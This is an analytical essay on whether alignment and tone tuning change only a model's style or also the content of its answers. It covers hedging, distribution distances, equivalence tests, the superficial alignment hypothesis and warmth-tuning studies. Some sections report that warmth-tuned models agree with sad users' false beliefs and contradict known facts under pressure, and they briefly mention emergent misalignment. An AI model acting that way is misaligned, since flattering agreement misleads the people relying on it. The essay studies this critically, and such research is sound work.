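Eikema and colleagues scored faithfulness by the gap between how certain an answer sounds and how confident the model is, averaged over different levels of confidence. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0.5 means the two are unrelated. The three original models scored 0.52 or 0.53. Asking them to express uncertainty raised their scores only to 0.55 to 0.59. After tuning with hedges worked into the sentence, they scored 0.71, 0.78 and 0.79. The largest model's accuracy on three sets of trivia questions fell by about 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

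### Why the guarantee stops at the training data

The pushforward argument applies to the hedged answers that the model learns from. The tuned model only approximates them. It is trained on a finite number of examples, training stops before the fit is perfect, and people will ask it questions that were not in the data. Any of these could change the answers.

The position of the hedge may matter too. In an answer such as "It is possible that Elmo did it", the model chooses the hedge before the name. If it has learned to write "possible" 70% of the time instead of 50%, and still names Elmo after "possible", then it will also name Elmo 70% of the time. A hedge at the end can't affect a name the model has already written. This might help explain why Eikema and colleagues found a particularly small shift in answers when the hedge came at the end.

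The argument has two possible gaps even before training. It assumes that a language model adding hedges to an answer changes nothing else, and the rewriting studies give reason to doubt that. Eikema and colleagues also balanced their training data across ten levels of confidence. If they did this by leaving out some low-confidence answers, they would have changed the proportions that are supposed to stay the same. In the example, dropping half of the Grover and Oscar answers but none of the Elmo ones would raise Elmo's share from 50% to 67%.

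The guarantee also depends on treating hedges as style. When Eikema and colleagues grouped answers by meaning, they told the judge to ignore expressions of uncertainty. One example they gave the judge treats "I doubt she married Bill Clinton" and "Bill Clinton" as equivalent answers to the question of whom Hillary Clinton married. Most readers would take the first as closer to a denial. Such cases aren't rare, since 34% of the tuned model's hedges on the main test set were "impossible". The accuracy measure checked only whether the right name appeared in the answer, so an answer that gives the right director's name but says it's impossible would count as correct.

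Eikema and colleagues wanted to know whether the model still favours the same names, so it was reasonable to ignore hedges. But if confidence counts as content, their edit changed the content of many answers. This change was deliberate and probably an improvement, since the original models sounded certain about answers they gave only occasionally.

### How far apart two sets of answers are

Eikema and colleagues measured the remaining shift with total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities for each answer. If the original model names Elmo, Grover and Oscar with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the edited model names them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the distance is ½ × (0.1 + 0 + 0.1) = 0.1. Changing one in ten of the original model's answers, from Oscar to Elmo, would produce the edited model's distribution.

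Measuring the distance between two models' next-token probabilities requires no sampling, because the models compute those probabilities anyway. One such measure, total variation distance, is also fairly easy to interpret. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared 19 models with 802 altered copies, most of them compressed to save memory or computation. The share of positions where the most likely token changed was close to the average total variation distance, with a median ratio of 1.05, so a distance of 0.05 meant that about 5% of the top choices had changed. For KL divergence, the conversion factor varied fourfold between models and texts.

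That ratio may not hold for alignment edits. Felicio found that compression pushes a model towards its second choice about as often as away from it, whereas an alignment edit pushes in a chosen direction. Token probabilities also mix style with content, so replacing "seven days" with "a week" adds to the distance just as a wrong dose would. Measuring content alone requires sampling whole answers and grouping them by meaning.

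Sampling makes identical models look different. Suppose an edit changed nothing, so the models before and after it both name Elmo, Grover and Oscar with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If 20 answers are drawn from each model, the difference between the two observed shares of an answer with probability p has a standard deviation of √(2p(1 − p)/20), which is 0.158 for Elmo, 0.145 for Grover and 0.126 for Oscar. The average size of a normally distributed error is about 0.8 times its standard deviation, so the expected differences are about 0.126, 0.116 and 0.101. Half their sum is the expected distance between the two samples, about 0.17. A developer who expected a distance near zero would conclude that the edit had changed about a sixth of the answers.

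The size of this error depends on the question. With ten equally likely answers, it would be about 0.37. The simplest remedy is to draw two sets of answers from the original model and measure the distance between them in the same way. Eikema and colleagues did this with 20 answers per set, and report that the distances between the original and tuned models were very similar to this baseline, with the differences centred close to zero. The version with the hedge at the end changed the answers less than asking the original model to express uncertainty did.

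A substantial change in the answers can raise the measured distance only slightly above the baseline. If the edited model's probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the true distance is 0.1, meaning that the edit altered a tenth of the answers. With 20 answers from each model, the expected measured distance is about 0.19, only 0.02 more than if nothing had changed. Averaging over hundreds of questions could reveal a difference that small, but it would be easy to overlook on a graph. With 500 answers from each model, the expected distance would be about 0.11, compared with 0.03 if nothing had changed.

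Grouping the answers adds more error. Eikema and colleagues compared the judge's groups with their own on ten questions. Raw agreement was 0.96, but most pairs of answers obviously belong in different groups, so even a poor method would score well. After correction for chance, agreement was 0.48 on a scale where 1 is perfect. If the judge often splits one answer into two groups or puts two different answers in one group, real shifts are harder to detect.

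### Testing for sameness

For questions with a known right answer, developers usually compare accuracy before and after the edit. If the difference isn't statistically significant, they may report that the edit had no effect. But when the test has few questions, even a real difference will rarely be significant. To support a claim that accuracy is unchanged, a developer needs an equivalence test, with a margin set in advance at the largest difference that would not matter. The usual version consists of two one-sided tests, one for each end of the margin. A model passes at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin.

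Suppose that a developer asks both models the same 500 questions. After the edit, 20 answers go from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right. The net loss is 5 questions, or 1 percentage point. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, set out the formula for the uncertainty of such a paired comparison. With b answers that got worse, c that got better and N questions, the standard error is

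√[(b + c)/N − ((b − c)/N)²] / √N

The standard error here is √(0.07 − 0.0001)/√500, or about 1.2 points. The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of −1, from about −2.9 to +0.9, so the edited model is equivalent to the original at a margin of 3 points but not at 2. McNemar's test, the standard test for a difference in paired results like these, gives a statistic of (20 − 15)²/35 = 0.71, which is far from significant. A developer who relied on this test alone might report no change, although a loss of 2.5 points would also fit the data.

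A difference can also be statistically significant and still pass an equivalence test. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of logic puzzles in English and Korean, uses both tests to compare models' scores in the two languages. Four models had statistically significant differences of up to 4.8 points, yet all four passed an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points. The margin has to come from outside the data, because whether 10 points is small enough to ignore depends on what the scores are for.

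Testing against a narrow margin requires many questions. If 7% of answers change between right and wrong, as in the example, and the true difference in accuracy is zero, a formula in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) gives about 1,080 questions for an 80% chance of passing with a 2-point margin. But the formula accounts for failure at only one end of the margin, and the actual chance with that many questions is about 60%. Reaching 80% takes about 1,500 questions, or about 4,300 if the edit lowers accuracy by 1 point.

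Few developers seem to meet this standard. Singh examined 16 published claims that compressed models perform as well as the originals, and none came with a margin set in advance. Eikema and colleagues also call their accuracy losses minor without stating a margin. Their tuned model's largest loss was 3.6 points on 932 questions, which fails at a margin of 3 points. It would pass at 5 points only if fewer than about 7% of its answers had changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

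Passing also doesn't show how many individual answers changed. In the example, the net loss was 5 questions, but 35 answers changed between right and wrong. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) called such changes "flips" in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. They found that compressed models with nearly the same accuracy as the originals had flipped up to 13.6% of their answers. The flips roughly cancel out because a model tends to be less sure of its wrong answers, so a small disturbance changes them more easily, and some change to the right option. In Singh's collection of 1,707 comparisons, 145 pairs of models had exactly the same accuracy, but 128 of those pairs differed on which questions they got right.

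Counting flips understates how many answers changed, because it leaves out cases where one wrong answer replaces another. For example, a model that used to mistake pneumonia for bronchitis and now mistakes it for asthma has changed its answer, but its score is the same. Dutta and colleagues found that including these cases would raise their figures for multiple-choice tests by another 20% to 40%.

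Some answers flip for reasons unrelated to the edit. Kübler and colleagues point out that tiny rounding errors can change a model's answers even when the model is unaltered and always picks the most likely token. The original model therefore needs a second run here too. If 30 of its 500 answers flip between the two runs, the 35 flips after the edit are close to what we would expect without it. If only 2 flip, the edit probably caused most of the 35.

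The total also doesn't show where the flips are. If all 20 new errors were among 50 questions about drug doses, and none of the 15 improvements were, accuracy on doses would have fallen by 40 points, but the edited model would still pass overall at a margin of 3.

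## How much of alignment can be reproduced by restyling

Comparing answers question by question is slow, so some researchers instead make a change to an untuned model that seems too small to teach it anything, then measure how much of the effect of ordinary alignment the change reproduces. If the small change does nearly as well as full alignment training, the full training may have taught the model little too. Much of the evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis takes this form.

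### A thousand examples, or three

The first well-known case was LIMA, which Zhou and colleagues tuned on 1,000 examples. They took 750 of the examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a forum for short fiction, and wrote or adapted the other 250 themselves. The answers to these widely varying questions share a style. Without any conversations in the training data, LIMA gave an excellent reply in 45.2% of turns, and adding 30 example conversations raised this to 76.1%. But when they trained a smaller model on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange answers, ChatGPT's ratings of its helpfulness stayed about the same.

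Helpfulness ratings are weak evidence of factual accuracy. In a sample conversation in the LIMA paper, the model describes Neil Armstrong taking the first step on the Moon and, a few replies later, Buzz Aldrin stepping out first.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared a tuned model, Llama-2-chat, with the original model token by token. The tuned model answered 1,000 questions, always picking its most likely token. At each position, they gave the original model the same question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's next token. The original ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens outside the top three were mostly words such as "However", "Thank" and "Remember", and words that open a refusal, such as "cannot" and "sorry". Two other pairs of models gave similar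 results.

They then tried to get the same effect without training, by putting a fixed 1,011-token prompt before each question. The prompt contained instructions and three example answers in the desired style. OpenAI models scored the results from 1 to 5 on six qualities. With this prompt, the untuned Mistral 7B averaged 4.63, compared with 4.44 for the official tuned version. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, the tuned version scored slightly higher, 4.47 to 4.33.

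The token count is weaker evidence than it looks, because the untuned model always continues from the tuned model's words. An example from Lin and colleagues, which they use to make a different point, shows the problem. Asked whether Facebook had changed its name, the untuned Mistral with the prompt correctly answered that it was now Meta. The tuned Mistral answered, "No, Facebook did not change its name." Once an answer has begun with "No", almost any model would continue it that way, so nearly every token of the false answer would count as unchanged. If the untuned model had ranked "No" second, behind "Yes", the count would show no shifted tokens, even though the answer had reversed. Treating "cannot" as a matter of style is also odd when it replaces a page of instructions with a refusal.

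### Changing only the last layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, wanted to measure how much of alignment is superficial. They define superficial knowledge as what a model can acquire by restyling its tokens, without any change in how it relates tokens to one another. In practice, this meant that only one matrix could change. They froze all the layers that compute the embedding h. Only the final matrix W, which turns h into logits, could receive a correction ΔW:

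logits = (W + ΔW) h

To find ΔW, they gave the original and aligned models the same text and trained ΔW to bring the original's next-token probabilities as close as possible to the aligned model's, as measured by KL divergence. They chose this distillation over ordinary fine-tuning because outside data might have added knowledge that the aligned model didn't have. The training questions came from the same four collections as the test questions but did not overlap with them.

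| Test | Llama-2 model | Original | New last layer | Fully aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems solved | 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| Maths problems solved | 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| Answers both true and informative | 7B | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| Answers both true and informative | 13B | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| Highly harmful answers | 7B | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Highly harmful answers | 13B | 80% | 0% | 0% |

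The new last layer also reduced the toxicity score to zero, as full alignment did. Pooled over the two models, it recovered 58% of the gain in mathematics and 78% of the gain in truthfulness. Chen and colleagues conclude that superficial knowledge makes up a large part of alignment but not all of it. The size of that part depends on the model, as the same method recovered about 25% of the gain in mathematics for Mistral 7B and 38% for a small Qwen model. The truthfulness test had only 100 questions, so the gap between 66% and 68% is two answers.

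In one maths problem, the new last layer changed only the style of the response. James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the question is how far he runs in total. The original model answered 180 metres. With the new last layer, it explained its method in an orderly way but gave the same answer. The fully aligned model correctly answered 540. In another problem, about a bakery bill of $694, the "superficial" change altered both the reasoning and the answer. The original model added three prices without multiplying them by the quantities and got $203. With the new last layer, it worked out the cost of each item correctly but added them up wrongly and got $894.

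This can happen because the last layer has access to everything the earlier layers have computed, including any uncertainty about a diagnosis, and ΔW can connect that information to any word. The matrix is large enough to allow many such changes, with about 131 million entries in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 (32,000 tokens by 4,096 activations). The truthfulness scores also suggest that content changed, because a model is unlikely to go from 34% to 66% true and informative answers if the content of its answers stays the same. Chen and colleagues measured how much of alignment the last step of the computation can reproduce. Because that step can change content as well as style, the 58% and 78% don't measure how much of alignment is style.

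### Where more examples keep helping

If tuning taught a model only a format, more examples should stop helping once the model has learned the format. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) tested this by tuning Llama and Mistral models on growing sets of examples in mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law, P ∝ D^(1/b). With b = 5, for instance, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6.

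They also had GPT-4o sort the mistakes on maths and multi-step questions by type. Formatting errors fell little after the first 100 training examples, but reasoning errors kept falling up to the full training sets of 7,500 maths problems and 2,700 multi-step questions.

In another test, they trained one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 maths problems. The first solved 14.7% of new maths problems and the second 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers using the LIMA study's prompt, it chose the LIMA-tuned model's answer 84.4% of the time and the maths-tuned model's 0.24% of the time. GPT-4o apparently favoured chatty explanations whether or not the answer was correct. It did better on the multi-step questions, where it favoured the more accurate model by 57% to 20%. Still, the maths result is a good reason not to treat preference scores as evidence about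 content, and much of the early support for the hypothesis came from such scores.

It is less clear that the models learned to reason, rather than to use an existing ability more reliably. Raghavendra and colleagues wrote questions about 100 news events from after Llama-3 8B's training data ended. The model answered 8% of the direct questions correctly before tuning and 32% after tuning on multi-step questions that contained nothing about these events. The extra correct answers can't have come from facts in the tuning data, so a large gain in accuracy doesn't by itself show that tuning added knowledge.

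### The shortest program that reaches a score

Vergara-Browne and colleagues try to settle the dispute by replacing "superficial" with a quantity. They define the complexity of a task T, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score δ on the task when it can use the model:

C(T at score δ | model) = min { length of P : score of P with the model ≥ δ }

On this definition, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that, with access to a pretrained model, a short program is enough for many tasks that would otherwise need a very long one. A similar idea appears earlier in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), which reports that about 200 numbers, less than a kilobyte, were enough to adapt a pretrained model to a standard language task.

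No procedure can compute the shortest length in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues search for short programs and treat the best ones they find as upper bounds. They look in three places, which match three earlier arguments for the hypothesis:

- The program can contain a few training examples and fine-tune the model on them before answering.
- It can contain the weights of a small adapter, such as a LoRA correction.
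- It can contain a prompt and leave the model's parameters alone.

The model itself is used to compress the examples and prompts. A token to which the model assigns probability 1/2 takes one bit to store, and one with probability 1/1,000 takes about ten, so text that the model predicts well takes very little space. Standard software libraries don't count towards a program's length. In general, prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, training examples among medium ones and adapters among the longest.

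The untuned models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the problems on a test of grade-school maths. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes), including its code, raised the score of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo3 to 72.2%, and a program of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%.

These figures partly reconcile the two sides. A good score needs very little information, as Zhou and colleagues thought. But gaining the last 6 points took a program about 275 times as long, and much longer programs did not improve the score substantially. Raghavendra and colleagues asked when performance stops improving, which depends on how these longer programs score.

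The experiments on already tuned models are harder to interpret. Before the developers' post-training of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the score on the maths test levelled off only when the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of a full copy of the model. After post-training, extra length beyond about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference. Vergara-Browne and colleagues take this to mean that post-training makes existing knowledge much easier to reach. The result doesn't show that post-training added gigabytes of information, because they may have missed a shorter program and the post-training data included the training problems for this test. Nor does a 545-byte program show that the developers' post-training changed little. It shows that one small edit can reach a given score, but the edit the developers actually made may have been larger and may have different effects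 elsewhere.

### Small is not the same as stylistic

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) report an even smaller edit in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They trained just 13 numbers (26 bytes) in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, using reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. This raised the model's score on the same maths test from 76% to 91%, while supervised fine-tuning of 13 numbers reached only 83%. They suggest that reinforcement learning needs less capacity because its useful signal contains so little information. Marking four attempts at a problem right or wrong gives the model at most four bits, whereas a written solution also contains many irrelevant details for it to absorb.

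They suggest that such a small edit might work because the model already had the knowledge and "only the *style* has to change for task success". For example, the model might just have learned to write longer solutions. This theory could well be true in this case, but the size of the edit is not evidence for it.

The instruction "Always deny pneumonia." takes up 22 bytes even without compression, which is less than the 13 numbers take up. It would make a model that follows instructions give a false answer for every patient with pneumonia. Even with the roughly 3,700 bits of code that Vergara-Browne and colleagues needed to run a prompt, the whole program would be shorter than their 4,358-bit one.

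Conversely, a long edit can leave content unchanged. A house style that respells 20,000 words of about eight letters each takes around 160 kilobytes to store before compression, but it need not change any claims.

A short description limits how much the edit can add that the model doesn't already contain. Suppose a developer wants to teach a model the outcomes of 10,000 fair coin tosses. No program much shorter than 10,000 bits can do this reliably, because the model can't predict the tosses. But if the model can already answer 10,000 yes-or-no questions correctly, the instruction "Give the wrong answer" reverses all of its answers while adding almost no new information.

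Selecting among things that a model has already read can also change content. Zhou and colleagues describe alignment as selecting a subdistribution of formats, but the pretraining text contains both careful medical advice and advertisements for miracle cures. Selecting one or the other takes very few bits but affects what the model tells a patient about antibiotics. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how few bits a selection can take with a toy learner that starts with 1,024 equally likely rules. If only one rule fits the first example, that example identifies the rule and removes ten bits of uncertainty. The calculation is the same whether the rule concerns punctuation or medicine.

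Donoway and colleagues propose a measure of how much a model absorbs in fine-tuning. For each training example, they take the model's prediction error just before it trains on that example, subtract the finished model's average error on new examples, and add up the differences. They state that this is a measure of predictive compression and not of semantic information. Two of their toy cases show how a change in content could escape it:

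- A model trained on random labels may memorise them, but the measure stays near zero because the labels don't help with new examples. False doses for 50 drugs, in no particular pattern, could likewise go unnoticed if the new examples were about other drugs.
- A rule that saves one bit on 1% of inputs improves the average by only 0.01 bits per example. A small average could therefore hide a serious change on a few questions, just as overall accuracy can.

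A small edit isn't necessarily shallow. Chen and colleagues changed only the last layer, but that layer has millions of entries. Morris and colleagues trained 13 numbers, but they shared each number across many matrices throughout the model. Both edits could reasonably be called superficial, but nothing in their design limits them to changing style.

### Models trained to reason

Several comparisons find that reinforcement learning changes few tokens even in reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. These models look like a hard case for the hypothesis because developers train them at length this way and their scores rise a great deal. In an example from *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), reinforcement learning changed the ranking of 15 tokens in an answer to a maths question, among them "Now", "define" and "add", while supervised fine-tuning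 changed 390. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) likewise found substantial shifts at only a small fraction of token positions.

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examines the positions where the original model and the trained model rank different tokens first. The trained model's top token was almost always among the original's top five, and its average rank there was about second. These differences tended to occur where the original's prediction was uncertain. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes related evidence from repeated attempts. If a problem counts as solved when any of k attempts is right, original models match their trained versions once k is large enough. Original models also sometimes backtrack and check their work. Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning also teaches new abilities.

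How much can be reproduced may depend on the kind of training. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) tries to rebuild reasoning models by steering the original model's own mechanisms at the right moments. How well this worked differed greatly between models trained by reinforcement learning and models trained to imitate another model's reasoning, which suggests that the two kinds of model had learned different things.

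Supporters of the hypothesis can therefore still argue that much of what tuning brings out was already available in the original model, and that a surprisingly small edit is enough to do it. This evidence comes largely from mathematics, and Morris and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to other fields. They also found that Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models, and note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. Critics can argue that tuning teaches format long before performance levels off, that a new last layer recovers only part of the gain in mathematics, and that reaching the best scores takes far more information than reaching a passable one.

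Alignment training can change the content of a model's answers even if the supporters are right about where the knowledge comes from. Suppose the original model gives the correct diagnosis in 5% of its attempts, which means it has a 99.4% chance of giving it at least once in 100 attempts. If training raises the 5% to 90%, the model has learned no diagnosis that it couldn't already produce, but a patient who asks once will probably hear a different diagnosis from the one the original model would have given.

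## What else changes when a model is trained on tone

Most alignment training is supposed to change a model's answers, so it is a poor test of whether style can change alone. Training for tone is a better test, because the developer intends the content to stay the same. Ibrahim and colleagues published the best-known experiment of this kind as a preprint in 2025 and, with more controls, in *Nature* in April 2026. The models they trained to sound warmer made more factual errors than the originals, and the debate since then has been about why.

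### The warmth experiment

The researchers took 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online, containing 3,667 replies, and balanced them across six kinds of request, including factual questions, coding and advice. They told GPT-4o to rewrite each reply to sound like a close, supportive friend while preserving its meaning and accuracy. They then trained five models on the rewrites: Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral Small, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen, and GPT-4o itself. They measured warmth by comparing the probability GPT-2, an older model, assigned to each answer after words such as "My friend said" and "The stranger said". Warmth rose sharply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so they tested the models after two passes.

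The models answered the test questions in free text, and GPT-4o marked the answers. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical exam questions reworded as queries about a relative, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The original models' error rates had ranged from 4% to 35%. The paper's abstract reports a larger increase of 10 to 30 points. That range seems to describe particular models in harder conditions, since the averages in the paper exceed 10 points only when the user sounds sad or states a false belief.

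Ibrahim and colleagues added a sentence or two to each question, such as an expression of emotion or a suggested wrong answer. Sadness widened the gap in error rate between the warm and original models the most, while admiration for the model narrowed it from 7.43 points to 5.24. Anger and happiness made no clear difference. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals', and 12.1 points higher if the user also expressed an emotion. In the paper's illustration, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one sympathises and agrees.

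### What the controls rule out

Most of the warm models kept their scores on standard tests, and they refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, which suggests that retraining had not simply damaged them. But style tuning can weaken safety. Cheung and Yang (2026) found in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* that warmth training made models easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers.

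Length doesn't explain the errors either. The warm models' answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, and shorter answers contained slightly more errors. But adjusting for length reduced the effect of warmth only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

The most important control was a set of cold models. Ibrahim and colleagues trained the larger Llama, Qwen and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm ones throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the conditions. If retraining on these conversations were enough to make the warm models less accurate, the cold models should have become less accurate too.

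For Llama and Qwen, the warm and cold training used the same settings. GPT-4o's cold training was less stable and used a lower learning rate for that reason, which makes its comparison less controlled. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth.

The models in a final control got no warmth training, only a system prompt asking for warmth. Their accuracy often fell too, though by less and not as consistently. The largest drops were 14 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama, both when the user stated a false belief.

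### The same conversations without the warmth

None of these controls trained a model on the original replies. Shi and colleagues added this comparison in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, the main response to the study. They rebuilt the dataset from the same source and enlarged it to 15,870 conversations. One version kept ChatGPT's original replies, and a second used warm rewrites made with Ibrahim and colleagues' instructions. A third, the "adaptive" version, matched the tone to the request, with direct replies for mathematics, firm ones when a user was mistaken and warm ones when a user wanted support.

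They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on each version. The table shows the change in score from the untrained model, in percentage points. The first figure in each cell is for training on the original replies and the second is for training on the warm rewrites.

| Test | Llama | Qwen | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | −2 / −6 | −5 / −9 | −14 / −5 |
| Common misconceptions | −9 / −9 | −9 / −6 | −3 / −2 |
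| Medical exam | −2 / −3 | −3 / −4 | −10 / −9 |
| Grade-school maths | −14 / +2 | +1 / −3 | −27 / −23 |
| Honesty under pressure | −16 / −8 | +32 / +34 | −26 / −11 |

The first three tests use the same question sets as the original study. Averaged over these tests and the three models, training on the original replies lowered scores by 6.3 points, the warm rewrites by 5.9, and the adaptive ones by 5.8. Tone therefore made little difference on average, though the gaps for individual models were larger and went in both directions. Shi and colleagues accept that warmth matters on some tasks, but they attribute most of the damage to distribution shift, meaning that the training data were unlike the test questions. The training conversations have many turns and cover many subjects, while the tests consist of single factual questions, so training on the conversations may make a model worse at the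 tests whatever tone the replies use.

This is good evidence that retraining alone can do as much damage as Ibrahim and colleagues attributed to warmth. It is weaker evidence that retraining did so in their experiment, because Shi and colleagues trained their models on about five times as many conversations (15,870 once, compared with 1,617 twice) and at twice the learning rate. More training at a higher rate generally changes a model more, so it should also cause more forgetting.

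The two studies also used different kinds of tests. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of the misconception and medical questions, and required exact-match answers to the trivia questions. Ibrahim and colleagues found their effect in free-text answers, while their warm models mostly maintained their performance on a multiple-choice knowledge test. A model that can pick the right option from a list may still give in to a worried user in conversation.

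The reply doesn't test the result about false beliefs very well either. Its test of agreement with users consists of opinion questions on philosophy, politics and language research. The models already sided with the user more than 93% of the time before warmth training, so the training could hardly have raised that rate much.

### Does matching the data remove the cost?

Shi and colleagues also built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples whose subjects were closer to those of the tests. Models trained on a warm version of this set lost an average of 0.6 points on the three shared tests, while models trained on the warm conversations lost 5.9. They conclude that the earlier losses came more from the mismatch between training and test subjects than from the warmth.

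That may be right, but they changed several things at once. The dataset was smaller, and less training is an advantage when the worry is forgetting, though they present it as a handicap. Some of the examples came from the training portions of the tests, which could have offset a loss in mathematics or medicine but wouldn't explain why the trivia scores held up. The edit may also have been weaker. On a five-point scale of empathy in counselling, the warm conversations had raised the Llama model's score by 0.81 and the DeepSeek model's by 0.94, while the smaller warm dataset raised them by only 0.14 and 0.09 and lowered the Qwen model's by 0.39. So the models may have kept their accuracy partly because they hadn't become much warmer, though Shi and colleagues warn that this scale is narrow.

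One result in the same experiment goes against the paper's title. The honesty test checks whether a model, when pressed to produce something misleading, contradicts what it otherwise treats as true. After training on the smaller warm dataset, scores on this test fell by 23 points for Llama, 9 for Qwen and 13 for DeepSeek. Matching the data preserved the models' recall of facts but didn't stop them from contradicting those facts more often under pressure. The experiment had no neutral version of this dataset, so warmth may not be the cause, but all three models scored higher when trained on the adaptive version.

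Shi and colleagues also tested the effect of emotional language by adding a sentence such as "I've been feeling really down about myself lately" before or after a question. This disrupted even the Llama model that hadn't been trained to be warmer. Its accuracy on a test of medical reasoning fell from 43% to 29%, and it sometimes gave the user details of crisis services instead of an answer. The Llama model trained on the smaller warm dataset lost only 4 points. But they didn't run this test on the models trained on the conversations, which are most like those in the original study.

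### Tone, retraining or altered meaning

At least three things could have caused the errors in the original study: the warm tone, the retraining itself, and changes of meaning that GPT-4o introduced when it rewrote the training responses. Comparing a model trained on the warm rewrites with one trained on the original responses separates out the effect of retraining, leaving the combined effect of tone and altered meaning. In the reply to the study, that combined effect averaged close to zero on the shared tests. The original study lacks this comparison, and its cold models are an imperfect substitute.

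Suppose that retraining on these conversations lowers accuracy by 5 points, but that learning to be direct and concise raises it by 5 points on factual questions. The cold models would then show no loss of accuracy. Of the 7.43 points that the warm models lost, 5 would be due to retraining and 2.43 to the warm rewrites. The 5-point figures are invented, but the cold control doesn't rule them out.

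Both studies may be right about the models they tested. The cold control suggests that light retraining does little harm to models with 32 billion parameters or more, and the reply shows that heavier retraining harms models with 8 billion. Only the smaller Llama was in both studies. It was the one whose general knowledge suffered in the original study, and Ibrahim and colleagues didn't make a cold version of it.

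Altered meaning is harder to assess. Ibrahim and colleagues compared 50 warm rewrites with the originals by hand. Even if none of the 50 had altered a claim, about 6% of the full set, or more than 200 replies, could still have done so. Models change the certainty of claims often enough when rewriting text to make this a real concern.

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* explains in its appendix that the cold replies were made from the warm ones, using a second prompt that told GPT-4o to remove the warmth and keep the information. If GPT-4o had put a wrong date or dose in a warm reply, the cold version probably repeated it. The cold models stayed accurate, so mistakes of that kind can't explain much of the difference between the warm and cold models. But the second prompt also told GPT-4o to "strip out reassurances" and validation of feelings, so if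 a warm reply told a user that there was nothing to worry about, only the warm models were trained on that sentence. If reassurance counts as content, the two sets of training data differed in more than style.

The experiments with system prompts avoid both retraining and altered data. Shi and colleagues gave the untrained 8-billion-parameter Llama the original study's warm prompt, and its score fell from 55% to 43% on the medical exam and from 74% to 58% on misconceptions. Both tests were multiple-choice, so warmer wording of a correct answer can't account for the drops. Trivia scores rose slightly, though, and the maths score rose from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the long prompt led the model to set out its reasoning. A different prompt asked for warmth only with emotional users and told the model never to agree with incorrect claims just to be supportive. With that prompt, Llama scored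 61% on the medical exam and 80% on misconceptions, both higher than with the plain prompt.

A request for warmth can change which answer a model picks, even without retraining, but the size and direction of the change depend on the model, the task and the kind of warmth. The original claim holds up best for sad or mistaken users. Forgetting facts would not explain why users' sadness widened the gap but their anger and happiness didn't. Neither study has isolated tone from reassurance. That would require training a model on warm replies from which people had removed every unsupported reassurance.

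### Swearing

Warmth is an awkward test case because kindness and reassurance are so hard to separate. Swearing should be easier, because a swear word can go into almost any sentence without changing its claims.

In an informal experiment in 2025, an independent researcher had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model write about random Wikipedia topics. A second model added profanity to the responses, with instructions to keep the facts and advice. Two models then screened out rewrites with other changes, such as hostility to the reader, leaving about 2,000 examples. The researcher trained one copy of Llama on the profane responses and another on the plain ones, then asked each copy open-ended questions, such as what it would wish for. The questions came from research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it give harmful answers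 on unrelated subjects.

The first problem was that the judge, a language model that scored the answers, gave low marks to profane answers that the researcher considered harmless. Changing the judge and telling it that profanity was acceptable reduced the bias but didn't remove it. The researcher then read the 75 answers with the lowest scores and found that only 10 were clearly malicious and 2 more were merely selfish. The judge had mistaken a change of style for a change of content. Judges that approve a rewrite too easily can make the opposite mistake and miss a change of content.

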